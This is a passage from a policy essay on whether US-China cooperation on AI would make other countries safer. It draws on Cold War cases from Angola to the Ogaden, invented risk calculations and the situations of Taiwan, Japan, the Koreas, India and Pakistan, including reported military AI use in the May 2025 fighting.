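In an invented example, a country at peace with its neighbours might have z at 2 and c at 3. It needs no inducement, because the bomb costs more than it is worth. A country with a dangerous rival might have z at 10 and c still at 3, so the reward and the penalty would have to add up to at least 7. Mexico and Senegal signed the treaty quickly. South Korea needed both a penalty and a reward in the mid-1970s, when it planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. The United States threatened to cut off help for a reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country,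 and South Korea dropped the plan. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The model treats the nuclear powers as a single player, so it assumes the cooperation between them that Coe and Vaynman set out to explain.

Their explanation fits what happened in 1977. That August, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed this, Western governments pressed South Africa not to go ahead, and the test did not take place. South Africa still secretly built six bombs, but gave them up before joining the treaty in 1991.

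In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China brought the United States and the Soviet Union together. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about Germany and to the Soviet Union's new ability to devastate the United States, which made both sides want a settled Europe. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's indefinite extension in 1995, finds that the rivalry had given hold-outs room to escape pressure, and that Washington enforced the rules more strictly once it had no equal. Pakistan's case supports that finding. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

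These objections weaken the theory's account of motives more than its account of effects. More than 30 countries have looked into building nuclear weapons and only nine have them now, which is hard to imagine if the two powers had armed their allies. Most countries are safer because so few have the weapons. The exceptions are those that gave up a means of defence without receiving reliable protection in return. In the 1990s, under American and Russian pressure, Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances about its borders from both countries and Britain. The assurances did not stop Russia from invading in 2014 and again in 2022. Keeping the warheads might not have stopped it either, because Ukraine had never controlled the launch codes.

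Little of this arrangement would carry over to AI at present. Washington and Beijing both want other countries to use their models, so neither yet sees friendly countries with capable AI as a problem. Few governments would willingly give up a technology they expect to make them richer. McDonnell found that rivals cooperate on nuclear risks more readily when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders look years ahead and when cheating is hard to hide. At least the last of these conditions does not hold for AI. Petrovics (2026) argues that even cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons has broken down in recent years, though it still serves American, Russian and Chinese interests.

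The two powers are most likely to apply joint pressure over AI on a narrow matter, such as keeping models with strong hacking skills away from criminals, because criminal use of these models harms both powers and benefits neither. Even then, the effect on other countries would depend on the terms. A rule that every country must secure its most capable models would protect them, but a rule that only the two powers may have such models would leave all other countries dependent on those two for defence.

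### A third country traded away

When two powers negotiate over many issues, each looks for concessions that do little harm to its own interests. The safety of a distant partner can be one of them. A power may stop selling the partner weapons, stop patrolling nearby or keep quiet when someone attacks the partner. The partner's rival then faces less resistance, so an attack becomes more likely.

In 1971 the United States hardly tried to stop mass killing in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, partly because President Nixon wanted to protect his secret channel to China. Pakistan's army began the killing in March, while Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, was carrying messages between Washington and Beijing. In July Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger flew to China from Pakistan. Nixon told his officials not to put pressure on Yahya. He had other reasons to favour Pakistan, including his dislike of India's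 government, and American pressure might not have stopped the army. Hundreds of thousands of people died, on most estimates, before Indian troops defeated Pakistan in December.

China did not ask for this, and it never bargained with the United States over East Pakistan. That makes the case more relevant to present-day talks, because a government that values a dialogue may give up a third country's interests without being asked, to avoid upsetting the other side.

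An agreement made without consulting an ally can sometimes leave that ally no less safe. To help end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President John F. Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey. He did not consult the Turks. The missiles were obsolete and stood in the open, which made them a tempting target, and submarines soon replaced them. Turkey lost a symbol of American commitment but remained in NATO.

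Partners who expect a bargain may also act before it is made. South Korea began seeking nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American soldiers. The withdrawal was meant to save money and had nothing to do with a deal, but Seoul took it as a sign that it might one day have to defend itself alone. A South Korean bomb would have created a new danger for every country nearby.

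### Angola and the Horn of Africa

The Basic Principles of 1972 also contained a promise about rivalry in other countries. The two governments recognised that neither could seek a "unilateral advantage" over the other, even indirectly, and still expect peaceful relations. The document didn't define an advantage or name a region, and unlike the naval agreement signed the same week, it didn't set up a body to hear complaints.

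In 1975, as Portugal prepared to leave Angola, three armed movements were fighting to take over. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed one of them, and the United States and South Africa backed its opponents. President Gerald Ford approved covert weapons shipments in July, two weeks before he signed the Final Act with Brezhnev in Helsinki, the high point of détente in Europe. South African troops invaded in October. Cuba, apparently without first asking Moscow, sent soldiers who held the capital on independence day, 11 November, and its force eventually grew to about 36,000. President Profiles' *Gerald R Ford Foreign affairs* calls the American operation "the antithesis of détente". Congress cut off the money that winter and the Soviet-backed movement took power, but the fighting continued, with pauses, until 2002 and killed about half a million people.

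In the Horn of Africa, Somalia was a Soviet client and Ethiopia an American one until both changed sides. Ethiopia's military government broke with Washington in April 1977 and turned to Moscow. On 23 July Somalia invaded the Ogaden, an Ethiopian desert region with a largely Somali population. The Heritage Foundation's *War in the Horn of Africa* (1978) pointed out that Soviet arms had made the invasion possible. The Soviet Union then flew huge quantities of weapons to Ethiopia, Cuba sent more than 10,000 troops, and the Somali army withdrew in March 1978.

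Carter wrote to Brezhnev on 21 December 1977, when the airlift was already under way. He hoped the two countries could work together to keep African disputes from growing into international conflicts, according to the National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980*. The two governments' hotline and signed promise of restraint did not stop the weapons.

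The war then damaged relations between the two powers. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, said that SALT, the negotiations to limit long-range nuclear weapons, "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". *Buried in the Sands of the Ogaden* (Wilkins 2019) argues that the Soviet intervention there did more to end détente for American leaders than the later one in Afghanistan. Others believe it showed that détente had already failed. Ethiopia and Somalia fared worse than either power. The Strategy Bridge's *To the Last Bullet* recounts how the regimes in both countries fell in 1991, after the Cold War had ended and outside support had dwindled. Somalia was left without a central government for years.

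### Did détente make smaller states safer?

The case that US-Soviet détente made other countries safer rests mainly on Europe. Berlin had been the most likely place for a nuclear war to start in 1948, 1958 and 1961. In 1971 the four powers that occupied the city agreed on access to it, and in December 1972 the two German states signed a treaty. Millions of West Germans could then visit relatives in the East. At Helsinki in 1975, 35 states accepted Europe's borders and promised to announce large military exercises in advance. Small and neutral countries such as Finland helped write that text. Israel and its neighbours probably also benefited because the American and Soviet fleets avoided an accidental clash in 1973.

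Africans benefited much less from détente. The superpowers could back opposing sides in Angola with little fear of nuclear war, and some critics think détente made Soviet leaders bolder there because they believed their relationship with the United States was safe. That is possible but hard to prove, and America's defeat in Vietnam probably encouraged them more. Portugal's withdrawal and Somalia's claim to the Ogaden would have caused fighting anyway, and the superpowers had been arming clients in Africa since long before 1972.

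Détente therefore seems to have made countries safer where American and Soviet forces faced each other directly, but to have done little for countries where the two competed through local allies. The evidence that détente failed to prevent proxy wars is stronger than the evidence that it caused them. Whether a government should welcome US-China talks today depends partly on which of these situations its region resembles.

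### A worked example of total risk

Suppose a region faces two separate dangers each year. A clash between the great powers has a 2 percent chance of starting a war there, and a quarrel between the region's own states has a 3 percent chance. These figures are invented. If the two dangers are independent, with p for the first and q for the second, the yearly chance of war from either cause is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

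An agreement between the powers then halves p. At first q stays the same, but later it rises, perhaps because a patron that used to restrain its client pays less attention, or because both powers send more arms.

| Invented case | Great-power clash | Local rivals | War in a year | War within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 2% | 3% | 4.9% | 40% |
| Agreement, local risk unchanged | 1% | 3% | 4.0% | 33% |
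| Agreement, local risk up slightly | 1% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 37% |
| Agreement, local risk up sharply | 1% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 43% |

The region is safer overall under the agreement as long as the local risk stays below about 3.98 percent. Roughly, the agreement helps if it lowers the risk from the two powers by more than it raises the local risk.

The effect of an agreement on a region depends heavily on the risks the region already faces. If an agreement halves the risk of a great-power clash, and that risk was, say, 4 percent in a region where the risk from local rivals was 1 percent, the local risk could triple before people there were worse off. In a region far from the great powers' forces, where the clash risk was 0.2 percent and the local risk 3 percent, the same agreement would reduce the danger by only a tenth of a percentage point. A rise in the local risk from 3 to about 3.1 percent would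 cancel the benefit.

If a great-power war would kill ten times as many people in the region as a local one, the agreement reduces expected deaths even in the last row of the table, where it makes war more likely. With a local war counted as 1 and a great-power war as 10, the expected loss per century falls from 23 to 14.5. That is a strong reason to welcome an agreement, but people who live beside the local enemy would bear most of the added risk and might not welcome it.

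The two dangers are also linked. A local war can pull in the patrons, as nearly happened in the Middle East in 1973, so a rise in q may push p back up. An agreement that ignores local rivalries could therefore lose some of its benefit for the two powers.

### What would count as evidence in AI

Observers can look for early signs that a particular mechanism is working, because a fall in the number of wars or attacks would come too late to guide anyone and could have many causes.

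| Route | Evidence that it is at work | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer clashes | The two sides use a channel to explain accidents, and change their practice after complaints even when relations are bad | No reported use of the incident channel |
| Limits on supply | American and Chinese developers delay models above the same danger threshold, and attacks abroad using such models decline | Each government restricts some technology, but they have no joint limit |
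| Copied rules | Other governments put the same tests or definitions into their own law and enforce them | The two have published no shared test or definition to copy |
| Joint pressure | Both make the same demand of a third government, with rewards or penalties attached | No known case |
| A bargain | One power cuts arms sales, patrols or support for a partner after a concession on AI, and records or officials link the two | No known case |

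Some of these signs would be easy to misread. If Chinese and American companies both delayed a release, they might be responding to the same frightening test result rather than to each other's promises. An agreement would be the more likely cause if the delay matched its threshold and companies that had wanted to release sooner complained.

Bargains are the hardest to detect, because both sides have reason to hide them. Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years. A government that suspects it is losing protection can't wait that long for proof, but it can track whether its protector keeps supplying weapons, holding exercises and sharing warnings about AI incidents. If these slow down soon after a summit, it can ask for an explanation.

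## Would Taiwan, Japan and the Koreas be safer?

American and Chinese forces operate close together every day near Taiwan, Japan and the Korean peninsula, so an accidental fight between them could easily start there. People in the region would gain more than almost anyone from an AI agreement that made such accidents rarer. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection, and they would lose the most if Washington traded some of it for Chinese concessions.

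Taiwan is the hardest case because its main enemy is one of the two powers in the talks. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no defense treaty with Taiwan. Its Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits it to supplying defensive weapons but leaves open whether it would fight, and China's uncertainty about that helps deter an attack. As an invented example, suppose Taiwan faces a 1 percent chance each year of an accidental war and a 1 percent chance of a deliberate invasion. An agreement that halved the risk of accidental war would cut the total from about 2 percent to 1.5. But if the same agreement made China more doubtful that the United States would defend Taiwan, and the chance of invasion rose to 1.5 percent, Taiwan would be no safer.

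Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States and host about 50,000 and 28,500 American troops respectively. A US-China bargain would have to go much further before it left either country to defend itself alone.

### How a clash could start near Taiwan

Chinese forces regularly come close to Taiwan. Just after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Taiwan's defence ministry reported eight flights by Chinese military aircraft, according to *中官媒稱川普表態不支持台獨 我陸委會駁斥非事實* (2026) from the Taiwanese public broadcaster PTS. Six crossed the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. Seven warships and two government vessels were also nearby, and four balloons drifted over the island.

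Both sides are adding drones, uncrewed boats and software that helps pick targets. In an invented example, a Chinese uncrewed boat approaches one of Taiwan's outlying islands at night, a Taiwanese one goes out to shadow it, and the two collide. A second Chinese boat turns sharply, Taiwanese software classifies the turn as an attack, and a gun in automatic mode sinks the boat. In a Chinese command post, another program recommends strikes on the island's radar and missile sites. Officers approve them, and Taiwan fires back. The crew of an American destroyer then has a minute or two to judge whether any of the missiles are heading for their ship.

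| Step | Rule that humans must be involved in major operations | US-China warning line |
|---|---|---|
| Two uncrewed boats collide | No help, since nobody has chosen to use force | Some help, if Beijing explains the movement and Washington tells Taipei |
| Software mistakes a turn for an attack | No help | Too slow |
| An automatic gun fires | No help, because one shot is not a major operation | Could explain the mistake afterwards |
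| Software recommends strikes on the island | Helps if the officer has time and other information | Helps if Beijing believes the explanation |
| American forces may join in | Helps most here | Helps most here |

The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen would therefore matter only once shooting had started. A warning line could help earlier, but it doesn't include Taiwan. Beijing broke off official contact with Taipei in June 2016, so Taiwan would have to send any explanation through Washington, and Chinese officers might suspect the Americans of covering for Taiwan.

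Losing a machine may also provoke less anger than losing a crew. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In September 2022 Taiwanese soldiers shot down a Chinese civilian drone over an islet near Kinmen, and no fighting followed. However, commanders who worry less about losing uncrewed craft may send more of them closer to the other side, which would make encounters much more frequent, though each would be less dangerous.

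### Taiwan in the 2026 summits

Taiwan came up at all three meetings between Trump and Xi this year, and most of what is public comes from the Chinese side.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American statements | Taipei's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Xi called Taiwan the most important issue and warned of "clashes and even conflicts" | The White House text left Taiwan out; Trump and his secretary of state said policy had not changed | Arms sales are a legal commitment and a joint deterrent |
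| Washington, September | Xi urged the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence | The White House fact sheet left Taiwan out; the US envoy in Beijing said policy had not changed | American policy has not changed |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump said the United States "does not support" independence | No known text confirms the sentence | The report is not true |

After the May meeting, Trump went further than the official texts. He warned Taiwan against seeking independence and relying on American support (DW, 2026), and he wanted both sides to "cool down" (Kyiv Post, *Trump Warns Against Taiwan Independence After China Visit*). President Lai Ching-te holds that Taiwan is already sovereign and so need not declare independence (The Online Citizen, *Trump warns Taiwan against independence after Beijing summit with Xi Jinping*, 2026).

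In September Beijing wanted Washington to "oppose" independence, which is stronger than not supporting it. Washington can decline to support independence and still leave the question to the people on both sides of the Strait, but opposing it would mean taking Beijing's side on the outcome. Beijing could then ask Washington to act accordingly, for instance by refusing visits from Taiwanese leaders. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) contrasted the American omission with the Chinese account. A day after the leaders met, Washington's envoy to Beijing said that US policy on Taiwan had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

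According to China's November account, Trump said that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan, which is old American policy. Bill Clinton said the same in Shanghai in 1998, as did Joe Biden after Taiwan's election in January 2024. But in February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, the State Department removed the phrase from its online summary of relations with Taiwan. If Trump did say this in Shenzhen, he returned to language that his own administration had dropped. In Xinhua's *One-China principle unshakable, DPP's "Taiwan independence" attempts doomed to fail* (2026), Ni Yongjie, a scholar in Shanghai, called it the first time Trump had said so publicly at a leaders' meeting.

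Taipei disputes the Chinese account that Trump said he does not support Taiwan independence. Hours before that account appeared, Taiwan's government had said the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The next day Chiu Chui-cheng, who heads the Mainland Affairs Council, the ministry that deals with China, told reporters that his officials had checked and that the report was "not fact", but he gave no details of the check. He accused Chinese state media of often speaking for other people after important meetings. He also said the Americans should explain what had happened, according to Global Times' *特朗普明确表态不支持“台独”，引发岛内震动* (2026).

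Earlier presidents said the same sentence openly, so denying it may seem odd. Taipei probably minded the setting more than the words, since Trump would have been reassuring Xi while withholding weapons from Taiwan. Opposition politicians drew that conclusion. Hsiao Hsu-tsen, a vice-chairman of the Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with China, called the statement a warning to the governing party, according to the Global Times article. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, which had good reason to quote such views.

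### Has Washington put Taiwan on the table for AI?

The public texts do not link AI to Taiwan. In the Chinese account that Xiong edited, Xi's call for human control of AI comes immediately before his remark that Washington should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, but neither is a condition of the other. In *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0*, Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) also treat technology and Taiwan as separate Chinese aims. Any link between the AI talks and Taiwan is an inference from the fact that the same leaders discuss both.

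There is better evidence that Taiwan has become part of the wider bargaining. Jerdén and colleagues report that after the May summit Trump said he was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth roughly $14 billion and called it a negotiating chip. That is hard to reconcile with the Six Assurances of 1982, in which the Reagan administration told Taipei that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. Taiwan's officials say Washington reaffirmed those assurances around the September summit, according to SETN's *駁中共「川習會」錯假敘事！* (2026).

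Taipei has also complained that Beijing keeps trying to tie Taiwan to "strategic stability", Xi's phrase for the new relationship with Washington. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council said in September that such stability was no excuse for annexing the island, according to yam News' *訪美大放厥詞言論不實錯誤敘事* (2026). The AI dialogue is part of that relationship, so a US president who wanted to protect it might delay weapons for Taiwan even if nobody mentioned AI.

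AI is an unlikely reason for the delay so far, because Trump was already holding back the weapons in May, four months before the two governments agreed on the incident channel. Trade also gave him a much larger reason to please Xi. Jerdén sees no confirmed new American concession on Taiwan from the September summit. But a delay can do damage even without an announced concession. Kou Chien-wen of National Chengchi University told PTS that Trump's government had approved no arms sales between May and September, and that a longer delay would suggest a tightening of American policy. Each new summit is another meeting that a sale might spoil, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami this month.

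Taiwan's chip factories give it some protection from a US-China bargain at its expense. They make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those that support the American lead in AI, so Washington would endanger its own AI industry by abandoning the island. That protection may weaken as companies build factories in the United States. A Chinese commentary, ifeng's *台媒：谷立言与特朗普立场渐行渐远* (2026), reports that Trump said in July he wanted the United States to have close to 60 percent of chip capacity by the end of his term. The commentary, which tells Taiwanese readers not to trust Washington, argues that Taiwan will then be easier to replace. New factories take years to build, so this is more of a concern for the 2030s than for the next summit.

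### Would a norm against autonomous weapons hurt Taiwan?

China's armed forces have about two million people and Taiwan's have fewer than 200,000. Taiwan cannot match China's ships and aircraft, so its planners want large numbers of cheap drones and uncrewed boats that could sink an invasion fleet as it crosses the Taiwan Strait. In 2025 its defence ministry announced plans to buy nearly 50,000 drones by the end of 2027.

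Taiwan's parliament, where the opposition has a majority, has argued over defence spending all year. The cabinet asked for a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion over eight years, but parliament capped it at NT$780 billion (Chuang, *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*, 2026). In June the cabinet requested NT$210 billion for Taiwanese-made drones to replace some of what it had lost (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones*, 2026). On 27 August parliament passed a law that allows NT$240 billion (US$7.56 billion) over six years, an average of about US$1.3 billion a year, with more possible if parliament agrees (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026). *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* (Chuang, 2026) describes the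 plan as uncertain because parliament adopted the opposition's version instead of the cabinet's.

These weapons may need autonomy because China would jam the radio links between drones and their operators. In Ukraine, both armies responded to jamming with software that lets a drone finish its attack after losing the link. Suppose Taiwan launches 1,000 drones at an invasion fleet and jamming cuts off 800 of them. If a person has to approve each strike at the moment of attack, only the other 200 can strike. This rule would weaken Taiwan more than China, which would also lose drones to jamming but could continue with missiles, warships and crewed aircraft.

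There are two good answers to this argument. First, Taiwan is not a party to the current understanding, which, as Bessent described it, concerns only the two powers and "major" operations. A Taiwanese drone could attack a landing ship without violating the understanding, and a decision to resist an invasion would involve humans anyway. Second, China has the world's largest drone industry and might one day send far more autonomous weapons across the Strait than Taiwan could. A wider limit could then help Taiwan if China obeyed it, although nobody knows how to check whether it did.

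A stricter American promise could still affect Taiwan through arms sales. Taiwan ordered hundreds of small attack drones from the United States in 2024, and Washington could require future models to wait for a person's approval before attacking. Taiwan's new law reduces this risk by giving priority to drones made in Taiwan.

The details of any wider rule would matter a great deal. If it let an officer approve attacks on landing ships in a marked area for the next 30 minutes, all 1,000 drones in the example could keep going and a person would still have made the decision. Taiwan could accept that rule, and it would be safer for fishing crews than one that let drones search for and attack targets anywhere until their batteries ran out.

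### Japan and South Korea

Japan would find it very hard to stay out of a war over Taiwan. Its westernmost island, Yonaguni, is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, and American aircraft would fly from bases in Okinawa. In a war game published in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies played out a Chinese invasion 24 times. Taiwan survived in most rounds, but American and Japanese forces lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The center concluded that the United States could not defend Taiwan without its bases in Japan.

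Japan has already had reason to fear that the United States and China would discuss it privately. In November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight beside an ally. As the quarrel with China grew, Xi phoned Trump and pressed him on Taiwan, according to TTNews' *Trump, Xi Talk Trade Security and Taiwan’s Future*. Trump then spoke to Takaichi for about 25 minutes, according to the Japanese summary in Geopolitechs' *Xi and Trump discussed Taiwan, ‘fascism and militarism,’ and the Russia–Ukraine conflict*. The Wall Street Journal reported that he advised her not to provoke China over Taiwan, but her government denied this.

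Before Xi reached Washington this September, the foreign ministers of the United States, Japan and South Korea issued a joint statement supporting peace and stability in the Taiwan Strait. Japan and South Korea also joined six other countries, including Australia and Britain, in a similar statement, according to Newtalk's *「川習會」後中籲美堅持反對台獨* (2026). The Japanese and South Korean governments evidently wanted to state their position publicly before the two presidents talked.

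The White House summary of that visit added a new irritation by recalling that the United States and China fought Japan as allies in the Second World War. Liang Wen-chieh of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council said that Beijing was using this history to divide Washington from Tokyo, according to yam News' *川普說出「美中是二戰盟友」是北京爭取如願？* (2026). Japan's and South Korea's reactions to the Shenzhen summit are less clear. PTS reported that Japanese media described Takaichi's trip there as diplomacy against a headwind.

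The US-China incident channel would do little about accidents between China and Japan. In December 2025 a Chinese fighter aimed its radar at Japanese fighters near Okinawa, an act pilots can take as preparation to fire. The two defence ministries had opened a hotline in 2023, but China reportedly did not answer it. Japan would benefit more if Beijing agreed to answer every crisis line than if it agreed to answer only Washington's.

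South Korea has little influence over the US-China talks, but as a founder of the military AI summits, it has helped write several international texts on the subject. The document from its 2024 summit uses the same broad wording as the Pentagon's promise of human control over "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Washington has endorsed that document, so Seoul has a text to offer if Beijing wants to go further than it did in Lima.

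But South Korea has its own reasons to automate. Low birth rates have cut its forces to about 450,000, while North Korea has more than a million soldiers. Like Taiwan, South Korea would want any rule to allow machines that guard a border or defend against missiles.

### North Korea

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea has about 50 nuclear warheads. The country has joined no international understanding on AI. In March 2025 its leader, Kim Jong Un, watched tests of attack drones that state media said used AI, and that September he called AI a top priority for uncrewed weapons. Outsiders cannot tell how well any of this technology works.

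A 2022 North Korean law is more worrying than the drones. It requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. This may mean standing orders to officers, with no software involved. Either way, it is close to the opposite of what Biden and Xi promised in Lima, because nobody in the leadership would have to decide to launch the strike once the attack began.

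South Korea's defence plans make that law more dangerous. Under a plan called Kill Chain, its forces would destroy the North's missiles if they saw signs of an imminent launch, and a related plan threatens the North's leaders. AI could help the South find mobile launchers faster. That might help stop a nuclear attack, but it would also give Kim a stronger reason to let his officers fire without his order. A false alarm in the South's software could also start a nuclear exchange.

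A US-China promise would affect only part of this. In a war, an American general would command most South Korean forces alongside his own, so an American rule on human involvement would shape their joint operations. The rule would not cover the separate South Korean command that runs Kill Chain, and it would not bind North Korea.

China could do the most to change that, because North Korea depends on it for nearly all its trade. But Beijing has been pressing Pyongyang less about its weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the UN panel that monitored sanctions on the North. In the nuclear talks they promised in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin could still ask Pyongyang for something smaller than disarmament, such as a statement that only Kim can order a launch. Kim might refuse, because the threat of an automatic strike is meant to protect him. A more modest use of the US-China line would not need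 his consent. If American sensors picked up an apparent launch that looked like a software error, Washington could ask Beijing what it could see and request that it contact Pyongyang before anyone in Seoul fired.

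## Would India, Pakistan and their smaller neighbours be safer?

A US-China agreement on AI would probably do less for South Asia than for Japan or South Korea. American and Chinese forces seldom meet there, and the most likely war is between India and Pakistan. India has about 180 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170, and neither country takes part in the US-China talks. In May 2025 they fought for about 88 hours with missiles and drones. China still matters to both because it is India's other rival and Pakistan's main arms supplier.

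### How the rivalries connect

China builds up its forces mainly with the United States in mind, while India focuses on China and Pakistan, and Pakistan focuses on India. Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, describes the India-Pakistan rivalry as existing under China's shadow and says that Pakistan sees China as a benefactor, while India regards it with suspicion.

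Arms sales show the same pattern. China supplied 80 percent of Pakistan's imported weapons in 2021–25, up from 73 percent in the previous five years (Dawn's *Pakistan’s arms imports ‘grow 66pc with Chinese help’*, 2026). Siemon Wezeman of the arms-research institute SIPRI says India imports so many weapons because of the threat it sees from China and its long conflict with Pakistan, the biggest buyer of Chinese weapons (Deccan Chronicle's *Pakistan tops Chinese arms imports*).

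A US-China measure could in principle affect each country in this chain. If the United States and China promised to keep people in control of nuclear warning systems as well as launch decisions, and Beijing believed Washington's promise, China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack and might build fewer missiles. Indian planners would then have to notice the change and trust it to last before they cut their own plans. Pakistan would respond only if the weapons India gave up were ones that threatened Pakistan.

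The effect shrinks at each step. As an invented example, suppose China cancels 100 missiles, India cancels 30 in response, and Pakistan then cancels half as many as India. Pakistan would cancel only 15, perhaps ten years after the original agreement.

US-China dialogue could also make the region less safe. If China felt safer in the Pacific, it could move forces to its disputed border with India. India might also worry that Washington needed it less as a partner against China, and so arm faster.

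The promise would bind China but not India or Pakistan, so Indian or Pakistani software could still mistake a flock of birds for a drone attack. It also would not address the dispute over Kashmir, which both countries claim and where their crises usually begin.

### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers.

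Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary, finds that India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time. Pakistan said it had shot down six Indian jets. Clary found evidence for up to four losses, and India's top general later admitted losing some jets but didn't say how many.

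We know Pakistan fired Chinese PL-15 air-to-air missiles in that battle because Indians recovered the debris. An American official told Reuters that Chinese-made J-10 fighters had helped bring down Indian aircraft. It is less certain which weapon hit which plane, because Pakistan also has the Chinese HQ-9 air-defence system. But the Indian government's press bureau, PIB, said in a release that India's air force jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied defences and finished its mission in 23 minutes. Both governments were advertising a success, and the jamming would not explain India's lost aircraft.

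Over the next two nights India reported waves of Pakistani drones, several hundred by 9 May, which it thought were testing its air defences. Pakistan denied sending any until the last night. India used its own drones to hit Pakistani radars, including one in Lahore. India called this a reply in kind, but a Pakistani who believed the official denial would have seen an unprovoked attack on the country's second-largest city.

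In the early hours of 10 May, India struck at least 11 Pakistani air bases and radar sites. One was Nur Khan, a base near Islamabad in the same military district as the headquarters that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. The headquarters is more than a kilometre from the base, and Clary finds no good evidence that India attacked a nuclear site. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time. That morning Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but about three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled.

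Fewer than 200 people died in the May 2025 crisis, many of them probably from shelling in Kashmir. McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, and concluded that most of the escalation was deliberate, with each government believing it could keep control.

### The hotline and the mediators

The Indian and Pakistani directors-general of military operations have a direct telephone line. India says it used the line on 7 May to offer to stop if Pakistan did not escalate. On 10 May Pakistan's director-general called at 9:15 a.m. Indian time and his counterpart didn't answer. India said he was in a meeting, but Clary thinks New Delhi was probably deciding what to say. The two generals spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30.

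McClafferty's interviewees valued the line, though the two armies had not used it at all in some earlier crises. The generals could agree on a ceasefire only once their political leaders wanted one, and the US-China incident channel would have the same limitation.

Much of the pressure on India and Pakistan to stop fighting came from American officials. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after Washington received alarming intelligence, he phoned Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then lobbied Pakistan's army chief and both countries' foreign ministers. Pakistan publicly thanked the United States, but India insists that the two armies settled the matter themselves.

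Saudi Arabia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Britain also urged restraint. China's role is unclear. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in December 2025 that China had mediated, which India denied. An Indian general had earlier accused China of giving Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the fighting. If both claims are true, China was helping Pakistan fight while mediating between the two countries.

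### What is known about AI in the fighting

Most of the detail comes from one briefing by the Indian army in October 2025. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run its information systems during the fighting, said the army had combined 23 applications into a single picture of the battlefield. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation* reports that one system had learned from 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements. Sahni said that, with live information added, it was 94 percent accurate in predicting where a gun or missile unit would be on the border. Another application forecast wind and weather 48 hours ahead for the artillery. He said a human stayed "in the loop".

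The Indian army's admission that it used AI is believable, but nobody outside the army has checked the 94 percent accuracy figure. The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor* repeats it from the same officer, so it is not independent confirmation. The figure is also hard to interpret. If the software named 200 positions and was right about 94 percent of them, it was wrong about 12, and a shell fired at any of those might have hit a village. The figure doesn't show how many guns the software missed.

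| Reported use of AI | Public evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Indian software predicts the positions of guns and missiles | A briefing by the Indian army | Shows that the army used AI, but not how accurate it was |
| Indian drones home in on radars | Videos, and debris in Pakistan | Good evidence of the attacks; the homing technique is decades old |
| AI coordinates Pakistani drone swarms | Large numbers of drones, on India's account | Does not show that AI coordinated them |
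| Fake video and audio of leaders | The clips themselves, and interviews in both countries | Good evidence that they circulated, but not that they changed a decision |
| AI advises on nuclear weapons | None | No reason to think it happened |

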